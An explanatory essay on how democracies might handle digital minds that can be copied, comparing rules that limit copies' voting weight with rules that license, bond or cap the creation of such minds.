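# Regulating the creation of digital minds instead of their votes

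## The problem of voters who can be manufactured

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware and has interests of its own, so that its life can go well or badly for it. It could be a brain emulation (software that reproduces a particular human brain closely enough to think and remember as that person does) or an AI with a quite different design. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, and philosophers disagree about whether any existing AI has interests. A few philosophers and legal scholars have asked how a democracy could include digital minds, and they keep running into the problem that if such minds can vote, anyone who can make them can make voters.

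The difficulty is worst with copies. A copy is a digital mind that somebody makes by duplicating another. It starts with the same memories and values as the original, and so presumably with the same preferred candidate. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, count fast, exact reproduction among the most basic features of software, so long as there is hardware to run it on. They leave open whether an exact copy is a second person or the first person running twice. (On the second reading, a thousand copies might be due one vote between them.)

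Equal votes have always depended on how slowly humans produce new voters, a biological limit that no constitution had to spell out. A party trying to win the next election can persuade people or get its supporters to the polls, but it can't manufacture more supporters. A child takes nine months to be born and, in most countries, another eighteen years to reach voting age. Raising one is expensive, and the child may well vote against its parents. So the electorate stays more or less fixed during an election, and the count measures the opinions of people who would have existed anyway.

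Shulman and Bostrom imagine humans who could make exact duplicates of themselves. They expect that such a society would amend its constitution, since otherwise elections would go to whoever could afford the most "voting-clones". Cheap duplication causes the problem, whether the people copied are biological or digital. *Ideas wanted*, a post on the forum Less Wrong, asked whether democracy could and should survive in a world of copied people.

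### The arithmetic of copying

Suppose an electorate has 200 million humans and one digital mind with a vote. Every week, the mind and all its copies duplicate themselves. After *n* weeks there are 2ⁿ digital minds, which is about 134 million after 27 weeks and 268 million, a majority of voters, after 28. Slower copying would only delay this. If the number doubled once a month, a majority would take 28 months, less than one US presidential term. The main limit is hardware, since the last doubling alone requires enough to run another 134 million minds.

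But a bloc can decide an election well before it is a majority. Suppose all 200 million humans vote and split 51 to 49 per cent, a margin of 4 million. Just over 4 million copies voting together for the losing side would reverse the result. They would make up about 2 per cent of the enlarged electorate, and the bloc that doubles every week would have that many copies in week 22.

The copies don't have to be unanimous. If a share *p* of them backs the losing side, *n* copies add a net *n*(2*p* − 1) votes to it. At *p* = 0.75, reversing the result takes a little over 8 million copies, which means one more week of doubling than if they were unanimous. At *p* = 0.6, it takes just over 20 million copies and 25 weeks. The danger comes from copying a skewed source, because copies of a fair cross-section of the humans would split 51 to 49 as the humans do, and the same side would win however many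 copies there were.

A digital mind's sponsor, meaning the person, firm, state or other digital mind that causes it to exist, can skew the electorate without intending to. A firm that copies its most productive worker five million times, purely for profit, shifts the electorate as far as a party that makes the same number of copies of its most loyal member. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) worry that selection among digital minds, if left alone, would override the values of existing electorates in favour of whatever reproduces best in the very short run.

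### Which right to take away

The legal scholar Ryan Calo raised the problem almost in passing in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015). He borrows from another legal scholar, James Boyle, the case of a machine that announces it has become self-aware, a claim nobody can discredit. Calo supposes that the machine has read *Skinner v. Oklahoma*, a 1942 case in which the US Supreme Court called procreation a basic civil right. The machine claims the right to copy itself, which is the only way it knows to reproduce. Its copies want the census to count them when seats in Congress are shared out, and eventually they want to vote. Granting all this to a being that can copy itself indefinitely would overwhelm the system of government. Calo calls this the "Copy or Vote Paradox" and asks which right to take from the machine, "the fundamental right to copy, or the democratic right to participate".

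He doesn't answer it. His purpose was to show that scholars who write about conscious machines choose one manageable question and miss how much else would stop working. He also saw little reason to expect human-level AI in the foreseeable future, a forecast that now looks wrong. But the puzzle doesn't depend on that forecast. It arises because three things can't all hold at once: unlimited copying, an equal vote for every copy, and an electorate that nobody can swamp.

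One could give up the third and let the copies win. If the copies are people with real claims, it isn't obvious that the older voters are entitled to stay in charge. Shulman and Bostrom accept that ordinary democratic principles would give a digital supermajority control, including over property and transfer payments. But the result would reflect who had copied most, and a rival sponsor with more hardware could reverse it the following year without changing anybody's mind.

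Bostrom and Shulman rule that option out. Once it becomes possible to mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, they write, "we must either modify one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate such creation". They put this forward tentatively, as one proposition in a long list, with very little argument. But it improves on Calo's question by covering minds that a sponsor designs from scratch to favour a cause, as well as copies, and by allowing for measures milder than abolishing the vote or forbidding creation.

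Their two options correspond to two kinds of rule. A being's voting weight is how much its vote or preference counts, with 1 as the full and equal amount, and a being is enfranchised if it has a vote or a counted share at all. A *weight limit* gives some existing minds a voting weight below 1, or none, for example by making a mind and its copies split a single vote. A *creation limit*, such as a yearly quota, governs whether anyone may make enfranchised digital minds, who may make them, or how many. In the arithmetic above, a bloc of *n* copies, each with voting weight *w*, adds *n* × *w* × (2*p* − 1) to its side. Weight limits reduce *w* and creation limits reduce *n*. (A rule against designing minds to favour a cause would affect *p*, but it is also a creation limit because it restricts which minds a sponsor may make.) A society could use both kinds at once.

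### Why a digital mind might have a claim to vote

This problem is hard only if digital minds have some claim to a vote. Political philosophers mostly give one of two accounts of who belongs in an electorate. Under the all-affected principle, anyone whose interests a government's decisions affect should have a say in them, while under the all-subjected principle, anyone bound by the law should. Neither principle depends on species. Laws about who owns a digital mind's hardware and who may switch it off would strongly affect its interests, and if the law gave it duties, it would also be bound by the law.

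Both principles include too much. A virus has interests in a thin sense, and some legal systems treat rivers as legal persons. The natural fix is to add two requirements. The first is having interests that matter politically, which on a common view requires a capacity for conscious experience. The second is being able to act politically, which may mean following rules or, on the most demanding version, judging whether the law is legitimate. An AI might meet either requirement without the other. A system that could suffer but couldn't follow a rule would have roughly the political status infants have now, while one that reasoned well about law but felt nothing might have no interests for a vote to protect. A conscious emulation of an adult human would meet both requirements, and so would every copy of it.

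These principles also apply regardless of how a mind came to exist. A mind's claim to a vote depends on its relation to a government, so a copy's claim is as good as the original's. Bostrom and Shulman similarly suggest that two beings have the same moral status if they function alike and have the same conscious experience, however each came to exist. They add that equal status doesn't always require equal treatment, and defenders of weight limits need this to be true.

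No known jurisdiction lets an AI vote, though there seems to be no worldwide survey of election law on this. The closest test involved a candidate, not a voter. In 2024, Cheyenne resident Victor Miller tried to run for mayor of the Wyoming city as "VIC", a chatbot that would make the decisions. Laramie County's statement, *Cheyenne mayoral candidate Victor Miller*, said that only qualified electors can be candidates, and Wyoming's secretary of state, Chuck Gray, told Fortune (2024) that this "necessitates being a real person". Miller ran under his own name and received 327 votes. According to OSET Institute's *AI Serving Elected Office*, a qualified elector is a US citizen who lives in the state and has registered to vote, so the requirement that barred VIC from running also bars it from voting.

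He tried again in 2026, for the US Senate, and sued when Gray's office turned him down (Cowboy State Daily, 2026, *Cheyenne Artificial Intelligence Candidate Sues For Spot On The Ballot*). A federal court rejected the challenge (KOWB, *Artificial Intelligence Run For Wyoming U.S. Senate Seat Rejected*). In Kentucky, state representative Adrielle Camuel has gone further and proposed a law confirming that AI can't count as a person (James, 2026, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*).

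If a digital mind appeared tomorrow, rules like Wyoming's would limit the weight of its vote to zero. Legislators didn't adopt these rules to address copying, and the rules have no practical drawback while no digital minds exist, or none that anyone recognises.

### How likely such minds are

The best evidence on expert opinion is *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025), a survey of 67 people conducted in February and March 2025. Respondents included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 20 philosophers and other academics, and 7 professional forecasters. The survey defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and asked respondents to consider only those with at least roughly a typical human's capacity for welfare. The median respondent gave a 90 per cent chance that such minds are possible in principle and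 a 73 per cent chance that somebody will eventually create one. The median estimate of the chance that one will be created was 20 per cent by 2030, 40 per cent by 2040, 50 per cent by 2050 and 65 per cent by 2100.

Those numbers are probably high. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample likely overrepresents people who find digital minds plausible or important, and the 7 forecasters gave a median of only 15 per cent for 2040. Still, a larger and more representative survey of 582 AI researchers and 838 members of the US public produced fairly similar results. Its median estimates for AI with subjective experience by 2034 were 25 to 30 per cent, according to *The Sentience Readiness Index* (2026).

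The forecasts of growth matter more for the voting problem. Caviola and Saad asked respondents to assume that the first digital mind is a machine-learning system and arrives by 2040, then estimate how long the whole population of digital minds would take to match the welfare capacity of a given number of humans. The medians were one year for a thousand humans, two years for a million, five for a billion and ten for a trillion. Combining these separate medians into one growth path isn't strictly valid, but it implies a doubling about every five weeks during the second year and every three to four months for the three years after that. Weekly doubling is therefore faster than the median expert expects, but not wildly so. A minority expected growth to take centuries. Welfare capacity is also only a rough proxy for the number of minds, because a few minds with enormous capacity could meet a threshold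 that would otherwise take millions.

Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, estimated the number of individuals instead: possibly hundreds of millions by the early 2030s and billions by 2050. He used a looser definition, based on observable traits such as stable goals and a coherent personality, that doesn't require experience. If a single model on one cluster of chips acts as a virtual friend to a hundred people, he counts a hundred individuals. That is reasonable in a forecast, but if an electoral roll counted the same way, a sponsor could add voters by starting more chats.

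The median respondent to the same survey expected that, ten years after the first digital mind is created, only 30 per cent of citizens would favour civil rights for such minds beyond basic protection from harm. If both medians are roughly right, a vast population of digital minds will exist before most voters are ready to discuss giving them the vote. A limit on creation adopted at that point could slow further growth, but it couldn't settle what to do about the minds that already exist.

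### Preferences that are counted once

Greater numbers can bring power outside elections too. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky 2004) proposed that a very powerful AI should aim at what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Whoever builds such an AI has to decide whose wishes to include. Suppose the rule gives each existing human mind an equal share and counts emulations as human. A man who can emulate himself then has a reason to make a trillion copies before the counting starts, which would leave the other eight billion people with 0.8 per cent of the total. The rule would also have to say whether stored minds count. If they do, he wouldn't need to run the copies, and a trillion of them could take up little more space than one because near-identical files compress very well.

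The swing-vote arithmetic doesn't carry over to this setting. In a close election 4 million copies can decide everything, and in a landslide they decide nothing. Where the AI's goals are a weighted average of everyone's preferences, 4 million copies among eight billion humans hold about 0.05 per cent of the weight whatever the others want. Small-scale copying buys little, but every extra copy buys something. (Yudkowsky's own scheme may be less exposed than a plain average, since "coherent" suggests looking for where people's extrapolated wishes agree. How much copying would gain depends on details that he left open.)

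The more important difference is that elections are repeated. The sponsor has to keep the copies running, or make new ones, for every vote, and the other voters can change the law once they see what is happening, if they still have the numbers. With a single count, the copies need to exist for only one day. The sponsor can delete them the next morning, and if the AI is powerful enough to keep its goals, no later vote will correct the result.

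A single count allows one remedy that elections don't, a cut-off date. The designers could include only minds that existed before they announced the plan, so last-minute copying would gain nothing. In elections, a permanent cut-off would disenfranchise every later generation. Even for a single count, the date is hard to defend as neutral, because it locks in the results of all earlier reproduction, and its defenders would have to explain why growth up to that day was legitimate and growth afterwards was not. The cut-off is also a weight limit, since a mind created after the date but before the count gets a weight of zero. The alternative is a creation limit that lasts until the count is over, whereas elections would need one for as long as they continued.

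## Reducing the voting weight of copied minds

The best-known weight limit is vote-splitting, which makes a mind and its copies share a single vote. Shulman and Bostrom suggest it for people who can duplicate themselves. If someone with one vote makes *n* copies, each of the *n* + 1 resulting minds holds 1/(*n* + 1) of a vote. A commenter on *Ideas wanted*, the Less Wrong thread on democracy among emulations, proposed much the same thing. Everyone who has a vote today would keep it, and anyone who made a copy would divide their voting power with it, so the total would never change. (The thread began as a request for ideas from the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre where Shulman and Bostrom wrote their paper.)

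Other weight limits give a new mind no vote, either for a time or permanently. A waiting period keeps a copy's weight at 0 until it has existed for a set time, and then gives it a full vote. A cut-off date permanently excludes minds created after it. The most drastic rule denies legal status to every digital mind, which takes away the vote along with property, contracts and access to the courts.

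Suppose a digital mind with a full vote makes 99 copies of itself shortly after a cut-off date, and a company designs a quite different mind in the same week. If the waiting period is 18 years and covers every new digital mind, the weights are:

| Rule | Original | Copy, first day | Copy, after 30 years | Company's mind, after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote-splitting | 1/100 | 1/100 | 1/100 | Unclear |
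| Waiting period | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cut-off date | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No legal status | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The splitting formula is this simple only if the original makes all its copies at once. Suppose it makes one copy, so that each holds half a vote, and the two come to disagree about politics. The original then makes 98 more copies. If the whole family shares its vote equally, the original's side now holds 99/100 of it and the first copy 1/100, so copying still increases a side's voting power, though only within the family's one vote. The Less Wrong commenter's version avoids this because each mind divides only the weight it already has. The first copy keeps its half, and the other 99 minds share the rest. But then minds of the same kind have very different votes, depending on who copied whom and in what order.

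Deleting copies also causes problems. If a deleted copy's share of the vote returns to the minds that remain, the original has a political motive to delete any copy that changes sides. If the share lapses instead, the family loses voting weight with every deletion.

### Hard cases

Thirty years later, one of the 99 copies might have worked for different employers, made its own friends and come to support the opposite party. It would obey the same laws and pay the same taxes as its human neighbours, but each of them would have a hundred times its voting weight. The commenter argued for splitting the vote because copies would start with the original's opinions, so the political landscape would shift only when somebody changed their mind. This copy would have changed its mind, but the change would count for only a hundredth of a vote.

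On the day of copying, a hundred copies of one mind could be treated as one person with one vote, but that is hard to maintain after they have lived apart for thirty years. Each copy's share could instead grow towards a full vote as it ages. A sponsor willing to wait would then eventually get a hundred votes.

Read literally, vote-splitting gives no vote to a new mind built by a company, because the company has no vote to share. Yet that mind's interests may be just as strong as a copy's. A legislature could instead give each new design one vote, to be shared among its copies, but the company would then have a reason to release a million designs that differ in one setting.

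Shulman and Bostrom's suggestion fits people who choose to copy themselves, but it fits badly where the sponsor and the mind it copies are different parties. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine an emulation called Emma, which a company builds by averaging the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. Perhaps each volunteer should give up a small fraction of a vote for her, but they only lent their scans. Likewise, if a firm copies one of its digital workers without asking, splitting the vote leaves the worker with half and the firm loses nothing. A commercial market in digital labour would probably produce many such cases.

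Waiting periods also fail for copies that a sponsor has engineered never to diverge from the original. A commenter on *Ideas wanted* said the point of waiting was to let copies grow apart before they voted. Another replied that sponsors could design emulations not to diverge, and that evolutionary pressure would favour such emulations. After 18 years, these copies would all vote the same way, at full weight. The wait would still do some good because, as a third commenter pointed out, nobody could multiply just before an election and merge again just after it. A sponsor would have to pay to run its bloc for 18 years without knowing which elections would be close.

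Storing frozen copies until the waiting period ends would avoid that cost, so the period should count only time spent running. The law would also have to choose between time as the mind experiences it and calendar time. Shulman and Bostrom think digital minds could run thousands of times faster than human brains, given enough hardware. At a thousand times human speed, a mind would experience 18 years in under a week. If the law counted 18 calendar years instead, the same mind would experience 18,000 years before it could vote.

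Testing directly for divergence doesn't help either. Two commenters raised objections that seem right. One thought any required percentage of difference would be too easy to game. The other argued that a government which dictates how copies must differ, so that they vote differently, might as well skip the vote and set the policy itself.

Vote-splitting fully solves the problem of these permanently like-minded copies. A hundred minds in lasting agreement share one vote, so the election comes out as it would have if nobody had made the copies. A cut-off date also works, because it denies the vote to every mind created after it, but it creates a closed class of digital voters who may never age or die. Sponsors would then want to buy influence over the old minds or rewrite them, and somebody would have to decide how much an old mind can be edited before it counts as a new one.

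### What weight limits do well

Weight limits work against the original problem. Under splitting, each member of a family of *N* minds has a weight of 1/*N*. If a share *p* of them backs one side, the family adds a net 2*p* − 1 votes to it, which is never more than one. Even if the family's members outnumber the human electorate, together they carry no more weight than a single human.

Limiting the voting weight of copied minds still lets them exist. Shulman and Bostrom write that, on views that value creating good lives, a future full of digital minds that get far more well-being than humans from the same resources is immensely attractive. A weight limit allows that future. It also removes one reason for existing voters to fear newcomers, since another million copies no longer dilutes anybody's vote. The mind that copies itself loses little too, because while its copies agree with it, their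 shared vote goes where its own would have gone.

Vote-splitting doesn't address the other problems that copying can cause. Shulman and Bostrom point out that if a state pays everyone an equal basic income, a fast-growing digital population could drive the payment below what a human needs to survive. Public debate is also exposed, since a million copies sharing one vote could still all campaign full-time. In *Should AIs be people too?*, an essay for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on the risks of AI, Brakel (2026) warns that AI systems with free-speech rights could flood public debate because speaking takes them almost no resources.

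Splitting one person's share among their copies causes another problem when people combine preferences to set an AI's goals. It stops the man with a trillion copies from gaining extra influence, but each copy's wish not to suffer would count for a trillionth of a human's. In an election, voters can choose to look after those with little or no vote, as they do with children. But if an AI's goals are simply a weighted average of preferences, only its own weight protects a copy, unless others happen to care about it too.

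### A full life and a fraction of a vote

The main objection to weight limits is that they deny an equal say to beings whose interests are as strong as anyone's. Bradley and Saad come close to this objection in their account of Emma, whose mind ends up much like an ordinary adult's. They list ten ways the company that builds her plausibly wrongs her, and the last is wrongful disenfranchisement. Emma lives under laws and economic rules she can't influence. She can't vote, own property or make contracts. The company also stops her from developing political opinions, because it doesn't want to annoy its customers. Bradley and Saad hold that rational agents with her abilities have a significant interest in having a say over the arrangements that affect them.

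They also consider a more modest remedy, an officer inside the company who defends her interests. They think she may well need one, but that it is far from enough, because most of the institutions that govern her life are outside the company. The company could also send her to work in a country where nobody represents her.

Emma's voting weight is zero, so the argument counts most directly against cut-off dates and the denial of legal status. Someone with a hundredth of a vote still has a say, so an objection to splitting votes also needs the premise that everyone's say should be equal. The usual argument for that premise is that a government owes its subjects equal respect. Most democrats already accept the premise for humans.

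A sponsor might reply that the copy has a good life and would never have existed without the rule. Bradley and Saad answer a general version of this defence by arguing that benefits don't normally cancel wrongs. They borrow an example from the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in which having once backed a colleague's pay rise doesn't entitle you to punch her in the nose. They also argue that the bar for justifying mistreatment by appeal to a greater good should be extremely high, because history is full of atrocities committed against outsiders for the sake of insiders.

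Shulman and Bostrom share the worry about history and ask whether favouring humans over digital minds would resemble a doctrine of racial supremacy. They test a proposed rule by asking whether we could endorse it for humans in the same position. They expect that humans who could copy themselves would amend their constitutions, perhaps to split one vote among the copies. They argue that if this would be acceptable for humans, it may be acceptable for digital minds.

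It is a good test, but the prediction doesn't settle the question. Majorities have adopted plenty of unjust voting rules, and the duplicates would presumably want to be asked. The commenter on *Ideas wanted* applied vote splitting to humans too, to any copy "electronic or flesh", in a discussion that had just compared copies with children. If that covered ordinary families, and parents shared their two votes with their children, each member of a family would have two-thirds of a vote with one child and one-third with four. Almost nobody would accept that. A defender can say that children aren't copies, because they don't start with their parents' memories and often reject their parents' politics. That is true, but the copy that left home thirty years ago is by now a lot like a grown-up child.

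### Whether unequal votes can be fair

Democracies already give people unequal votes. Gosseries (2022), in *Should Old Age Votes be Granted Less Weight?*, a chapter of Bowman (2022), *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem*, points out that in the 2019 European elections each Maltese member of parliament represented about 80,000 inhabitants and each German member more than 850,000. A Maltese vote therefore had over ten times the weight of a German one. Most democracies give children no vote, make new residents wait for one, or reduce the electoral weight of citizens who live abroad. So a defender of weight limits can fairly say that whether an unequal vote is unjust depends on the reason for the inequality.

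Gosseries, writing about old people, gives three reasons why being affected by a government's decisions might matter for voting weight: people who live with a policy know more about how it works, care more about getting it right, and need protection against what others might do to them. These reasons can also be applied to copied minds. A copy starts with everything the original knew and has as much reason to care. It may need more protection than a human does, since a change in the law could allow someone to switch it off. None of this supports giving a copy a smaller vote than the original, though a newly designed mind's lack of experience might justify making it wait to vote.

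Angell (2024), in *Should We Increase Young People's Voting Power?*, defends giving votes less weight as voters age. Angell argues that people should have a say in proportion to how much a decision affects them. Elections shape policy for decades, so a 20-year-old usually has more at stake than an 80-year-old. Applying this principle to digital minds would make the copying problem worse, because a copy can expect to live as long as its original, and a law may affect a mind that doesn't age for longer than it affects any human.

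The exception would be a copy that its sponsor plans to delete after a few days. Angell measures stakes by what the options on the ballot could do to a person's interests. If one party promises to outlaw such deletions, the copy has more at stake than anybody, because its whole future depends on the result. Weighting votes by exposure time would still give it almost no vote, even though that seems a good way to deter sponsors from creating voters for polling day.

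Angell also considers giving everyone equal voting power over a lifetime. Suppose Art and Bart each get 100 votes for life. Bart lives through four elections and casts 25 votes in each, while Art lives through five and casts 20 in each. A digital mind that lived through a thousand elections would have a tenth of a vote in each, so this is at least a principled way to reduce the weight of very long-lived minds. But a copy that existed for a single election would cast all 100 votes in it, which would greatly help a sponsor who made copies to win that election.

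The most promising reason for splitting comes from Gosseries's discussion of small electoral districts. Giving their voters extra weight may help ensure that parliament hears a range of viewpoints. New copies share the original's viewpoints, so counting them separately adds nothing to that range. But ordinary elections don't discount people for agreeing with each other, and a million party loyalists get a million votes. New copies differ from party loyalists because they haven't formed their opinions separately. This difference fades as the copies live apart, so the argument supports splitting among recent copies and weakens every year.

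Gosseries finds the case for lighter votes far from conclusive even for the elderly. He objects mainly that a lighter vote can make people feel they are worth less. Copies would have more reason to feel this. A rule based on age treats people roughly alike over a lifetime, because most young people eventually grow old, but a copy remains a copy for life. A waiting period is the fairest of the weight limits by this standard, because every mind that lives long enough gets a full vote. It still disadvantages short-lived minds, since a copy that runs for five years under an 18-year rule never gets a vote.

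### Laws that deny AI legal status

Legislators have mostly skipped these questions and sought to deny AI systems any legal status. According to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), 12 US states have considered bills to do this since 2022, and four have enacted them: Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. The early bills had little to do with AI. Idaho's 2022 law, passed before most people had used a chatbot, also covers animals, inanimate objects and the environment. A Washington State legislator introduced a similar bill three months after voters in Everett gave legal rights to a river. That bill lists AI alongside weather and astronomical objects, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*.

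Tennessee passed a law aimed specifically at AI in April 2026. *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (Tennessee House GOP, 2026) lists attempts to run AI systems for office in Wyoming and abroad among the sponsors' reasons. According to the bill tracker FastDemocracy, the law excludes AI, algorithms, software, hardware and any type of machine from the definition of "person" in the state's code. It passed the House by 93 votes to 2. AI systems had no rights in Tennessee before, so little changed immediately. AI Frontiers explains that such laws mainly stop judges from recognising AI as a person later.

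Brakel welcomes the state bans and makes an argument about copying that the Tennessee sponsors didn't make. He argues that an AI system could become millions of near-identical systems overnight, which "one person, one vote" can't accommodate, whereas a river is a single thing and a corporation can act only as fast as the people who run it. He also cites a June 2026 poll in which 77 per cent of registered US voters said AI should always be a tool under human control, and 11 per cent said advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood.

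The argument supports a narrower conclusion than Brakel wants. He distinguishes "thin" personhood, the power to own property, make contracts and sue, from the "thick" kind that includes the vote. Copying threatens elections only if AIs have the thick kind, so to oppose the thin kind he needs his other arguments, chiefly that companies would use AI persons to escape liability for their own decisions. He also takes mass copying as given and asks only what status the copies should have.

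AI Frontiers accepts that a single company could create huge numbers of digital voters, and proposes a ban on AI voting alone as the better remedy. It considers a broader ban premature, partly because legal status might make advanced AI agents easier to control, since an agent that owns property has something to lose if it breaks the law. It adds that nobody knows yet whether AI systems could be conscious, and that a legislature can't settle this by statute. A ban on voting alone would be a clear improvement on Tennessee's law because it would address the danger from copying without barring mistreated minds from court. But it would still give every digital mind a voting weight of zero, however strong its claim to a vote.

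The Regulatory Review objects that none of the state laws or pending bills includes an expiry date or a way to review the science. Oklahoma's House passed its version by 94 votes to 2. A ten-year expiry date would have kept the ban in place for now and forced legislators to reconsider it. Alternatively, the law could require a review if the National Academies, the main scientific advisory body in the US, found that the science had materially changed.

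Either would help, but the excluded minds would have no vote on whether to end their exclusion. People who already have the vote are often slow to share it. Robert Goodin, another contributor to Bowman's collection, recalls that before Britain's Reform Act of 1832 a radical newspaper, the *Poor Man's Guardian*, expected the middle classes, once enfranchised, to help the poor get the vote too, but they didn't.

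Digital minds could find it even harder to get the vote, because these laws set their voting weight at zero and put no limit on how many of them anyone may create. In the example of weekly doubling, a legislature that gave digital minds equal votes in the first week would add two voters. After 28 weeks, the voteless minds would outnumber the human voters, and giving them equal votes would make them the majority at the next election.

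## Licences, bonds, quotas and prohibitions

A legislature could avoid that sudden reversal by controlling how many digital minds sponsors create and giving each one a full vote from the start. Nobody seems to have drafted such a law. Most of the tools for it come from people concerned with other problems, such as machine suffering or overpopulation, and would need some adapting to protect an election.

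### Licences

A licence lets a sponsor create a mind after meeting stated conditions. The most detailed licensing proposal is in *The Edge of Sentience* (Birch 2024), by the philosopher Jonathan Birch. He calls an AI a "sentience candidate" if there is a realistic possibility that it can have feelings such as pleasure and pain. A company would need a licence if it tried to create sentience candidates, or if its work carried even a small risk of creating one by accident. To get the licence, it would have to sign up to a code of good practice. If no suitable code existed, it might have to pay for one.

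Birch's suggestions for the code are tentative. The company would explain how the benefits of its work might balance the risks, and an independent panel would evaluate the explanation. The company would also disclose what work it was doing and the number and type of sentience candidates it was producing. It would immediately and publicly report any behaviour that scientists treat as a marker of sentience in animals. Birch's model is the licensing of animal research in the UK and many other countries. Nobody there may experiment on sentient animals wholly in secret, but the reviewers must keep what they learn confidential.

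Birch is concerned with suffering and doesn't propose a cap on numbers. His code would require a company to report that it had created ten million sentience candidates, but wouldn't stop it from creating ten million more. Welfare conditions generally don't limit numbers, because they apply to each mind separately. If one copy has a good enough life, so do a million others living in the same way. Copies may be easier to license than new designs, since the panel has already examined the original. The reporting rule would still be useful for elections, because no authority could enforce a quota without knowing how many minds there were.

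Conditions on a mind's design also wouldn't stop a group from creating voters for itself. One proposal is that a sentient digital mind must be able to say freely and accurately what it wants, refuse tasks for good reasons, and express a wish to leave its current situation. The law might also ban some designs outright, such as a simulation of a living person who hasn't consented. A political party could meet all these requirements by making a million copies of its chairman with the chairman's consent. The copies could refuse work and ask to leave, but they would all vote for the party.

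Voluntary rules would do even less, because a sponsor who wants votes has no reason to sign up to them. In *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research*, Butlin and Lappas (2025) offer five principles on research aims and procedures, the sharing of knowledge and public communication, and ask research organisations to commit to them publicly. That could help a laboratory worried about creating a conscious system by accident.

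A company that wants cheap labour would try to avoid needing a licence by insisting that its systems aren't sentience candidates. A party that wants voters would instead try to pass off cheap software as a mind. Birch calls the underlying difficulty the gaming problem. A language model has learned from so much human writing that it can reproduce the behaviour people take as evidence of feeling, whether or not it feels anything. This can happen without anyone intending to deceive. He thinks investigators should look at the computations inside the system instead, but they can't yet do this reliably. A licensing authority for digital voters would have to guard against both exempting systems that need a licence and accepting software that only imitates a mind.

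Regulators would also have to decide which projects need a licence. Birch admits that a broad rule would cover virtually the whole AI industry, while a rule restricted to systems that current theories treat as likely to be sentient would probably miss the most intelligent ones. He prefers the broad rule, since signing up to a code is a fairly small burden for a company. To protect elections, the licence would have to cover every mind with a plausible claim to vote, and regulators would still have to decide which minds those are. Covering only minds that already have the vote would be much simpler, since the state knows who they are and only they can swing an election. But a sponsor could then make a hundred million voteless minds without a licence and campaign to enfranchise them afterwards.

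### Whether a licence can keep sponsors out of politics

A licence could go beyond welfare requirements and bar sponsors from choosing a mind's politics. This would make digital voters less one-sided, but would not reduce their number.

Such a rule has some support in the philosophical literature. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, argue that an AI deserving as much moral consideration as a human should be free to explore values other than those its makers might selfishly impose. Bostrom and Shulman are more permissive, holding that designing AIs to have specific motivations isn't generally wrong, though some ways of doing it may be. Shulman and Bostrom point out that every culture tries to pass on its values by teaching and admonishing its young, but that a proposal to instil specific dispositions through genetic engineering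 would be more controversial. The analogy suggests that a sponsor could try to persuade a new mind but couldn't build in loyalty to a party or remove the mind's ability to reconsider.

Inspectors could enforce this for newly designed minds, at least roughly, by examining how the sponsor trained them. It wouldn't work for copies. The party chairman formed his opinions in the ordinary way, and each copy of him is as free to change its mind as he is, but the party still chose the copies' politics by choosing whom to copy. A company could do much the same with new designs by building a thousand of them, asking each about tax policy, and mass-producing only those whose answers it liked.

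A stricter rule would choose the originals by lottery. Suppose a sponsor has a licence for 4 million copies, and the authority draws the originals at random from willing voters who split 51 to 49. With a single original, all 4 million copies would still form one bloc, and the draw would decide which side gets it. With a hundred originals and 40,000 copies of each, chance would typically shift the margin by about 400,000 votes. With 4 million different originals, the leading side would expect to gain 80,000 votes because it has more supporters in the draw, and chance would typically shift that figure by only about 2,000. So the lottery works only if it picks a great many people. That might suit a government that wanted to increase its population, but it would be useless to a hospital that wanted two hundred copies of its best surgeon.

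Giving officials power over the politics of new voters is also dangerous. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that we should prefer to create minds whose preferences, taken together, don't conflict strongly with those of the existing population. This is sensible advice for a considerate sponsor, but as a licence condition it would let a government turn away minds likely to vote against it. Minds that objected to how society treats digital minds would probably be among the first refused. A ban on built-in party loyalty seems worth having despite its gaps, but a test of what the new mind believes does not.

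### Bonds

A bond is money that a sponsor must set aside for a new mind's support before creating it. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that if humans could produce babies by machine, they might require a bond large enough to meet the child's needs. This would stop people from creating children they couldn't support and leaving the welfare system to pay.

A digital mind may never age, so its bond should support it indefinitely. If support costs *c* dollars a year and money earns interest at a rate *r* above inflation, the bond must be *c*/*r* dollars. At 1,000 dollars a year and 4 per cent, that is 25,000 dollars. Support for only 80 years, about a human lifetime, would require a bond of about 23,900 dollars, so indefinite support costs only slightly more. A sponsor creating 4 million copies, roughly the number that could swing a close national election, would need 100 billion dollars.

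No ordinary campaign could raise that much, but the governments of large countries and the biggest technology companies could, and perhaps a few of the world's richest people. So this bond would stop most of those who might want to manufacture voters, but not the most powerful of them, including foreign states.

If a sponsor gets its bond back when a mind dies, it could create 4 million copies one year before an election, delete them all the day after, and recover the 100 billion dollars. The scheme would cost it only a year's interest, or 4 billion dollars, and repayment would give it a financial reason to kill the minds it created. The bond should therefore belong to the mind it supports and, when that mind dies, go to anyone except the sponsor.

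The price could also fall a long way. Shulman and Bostrom expect supporting a humanlike digital mind to become far cheaper than supporting a human, because hardware keeps getting cheaper and such a mind needs no food and can live in a virtual house. If support cost 10 dollars a year, the bond would be 250 dollars, and bonds for 4 million copies would total 1 billion dollars, which many companies could afford. The bond would also shrink if rapid economic growth raised interest rates. At 10 per cent, a mind that cost 1,000 dollars a year would need a bond of only 10,000 dollars.

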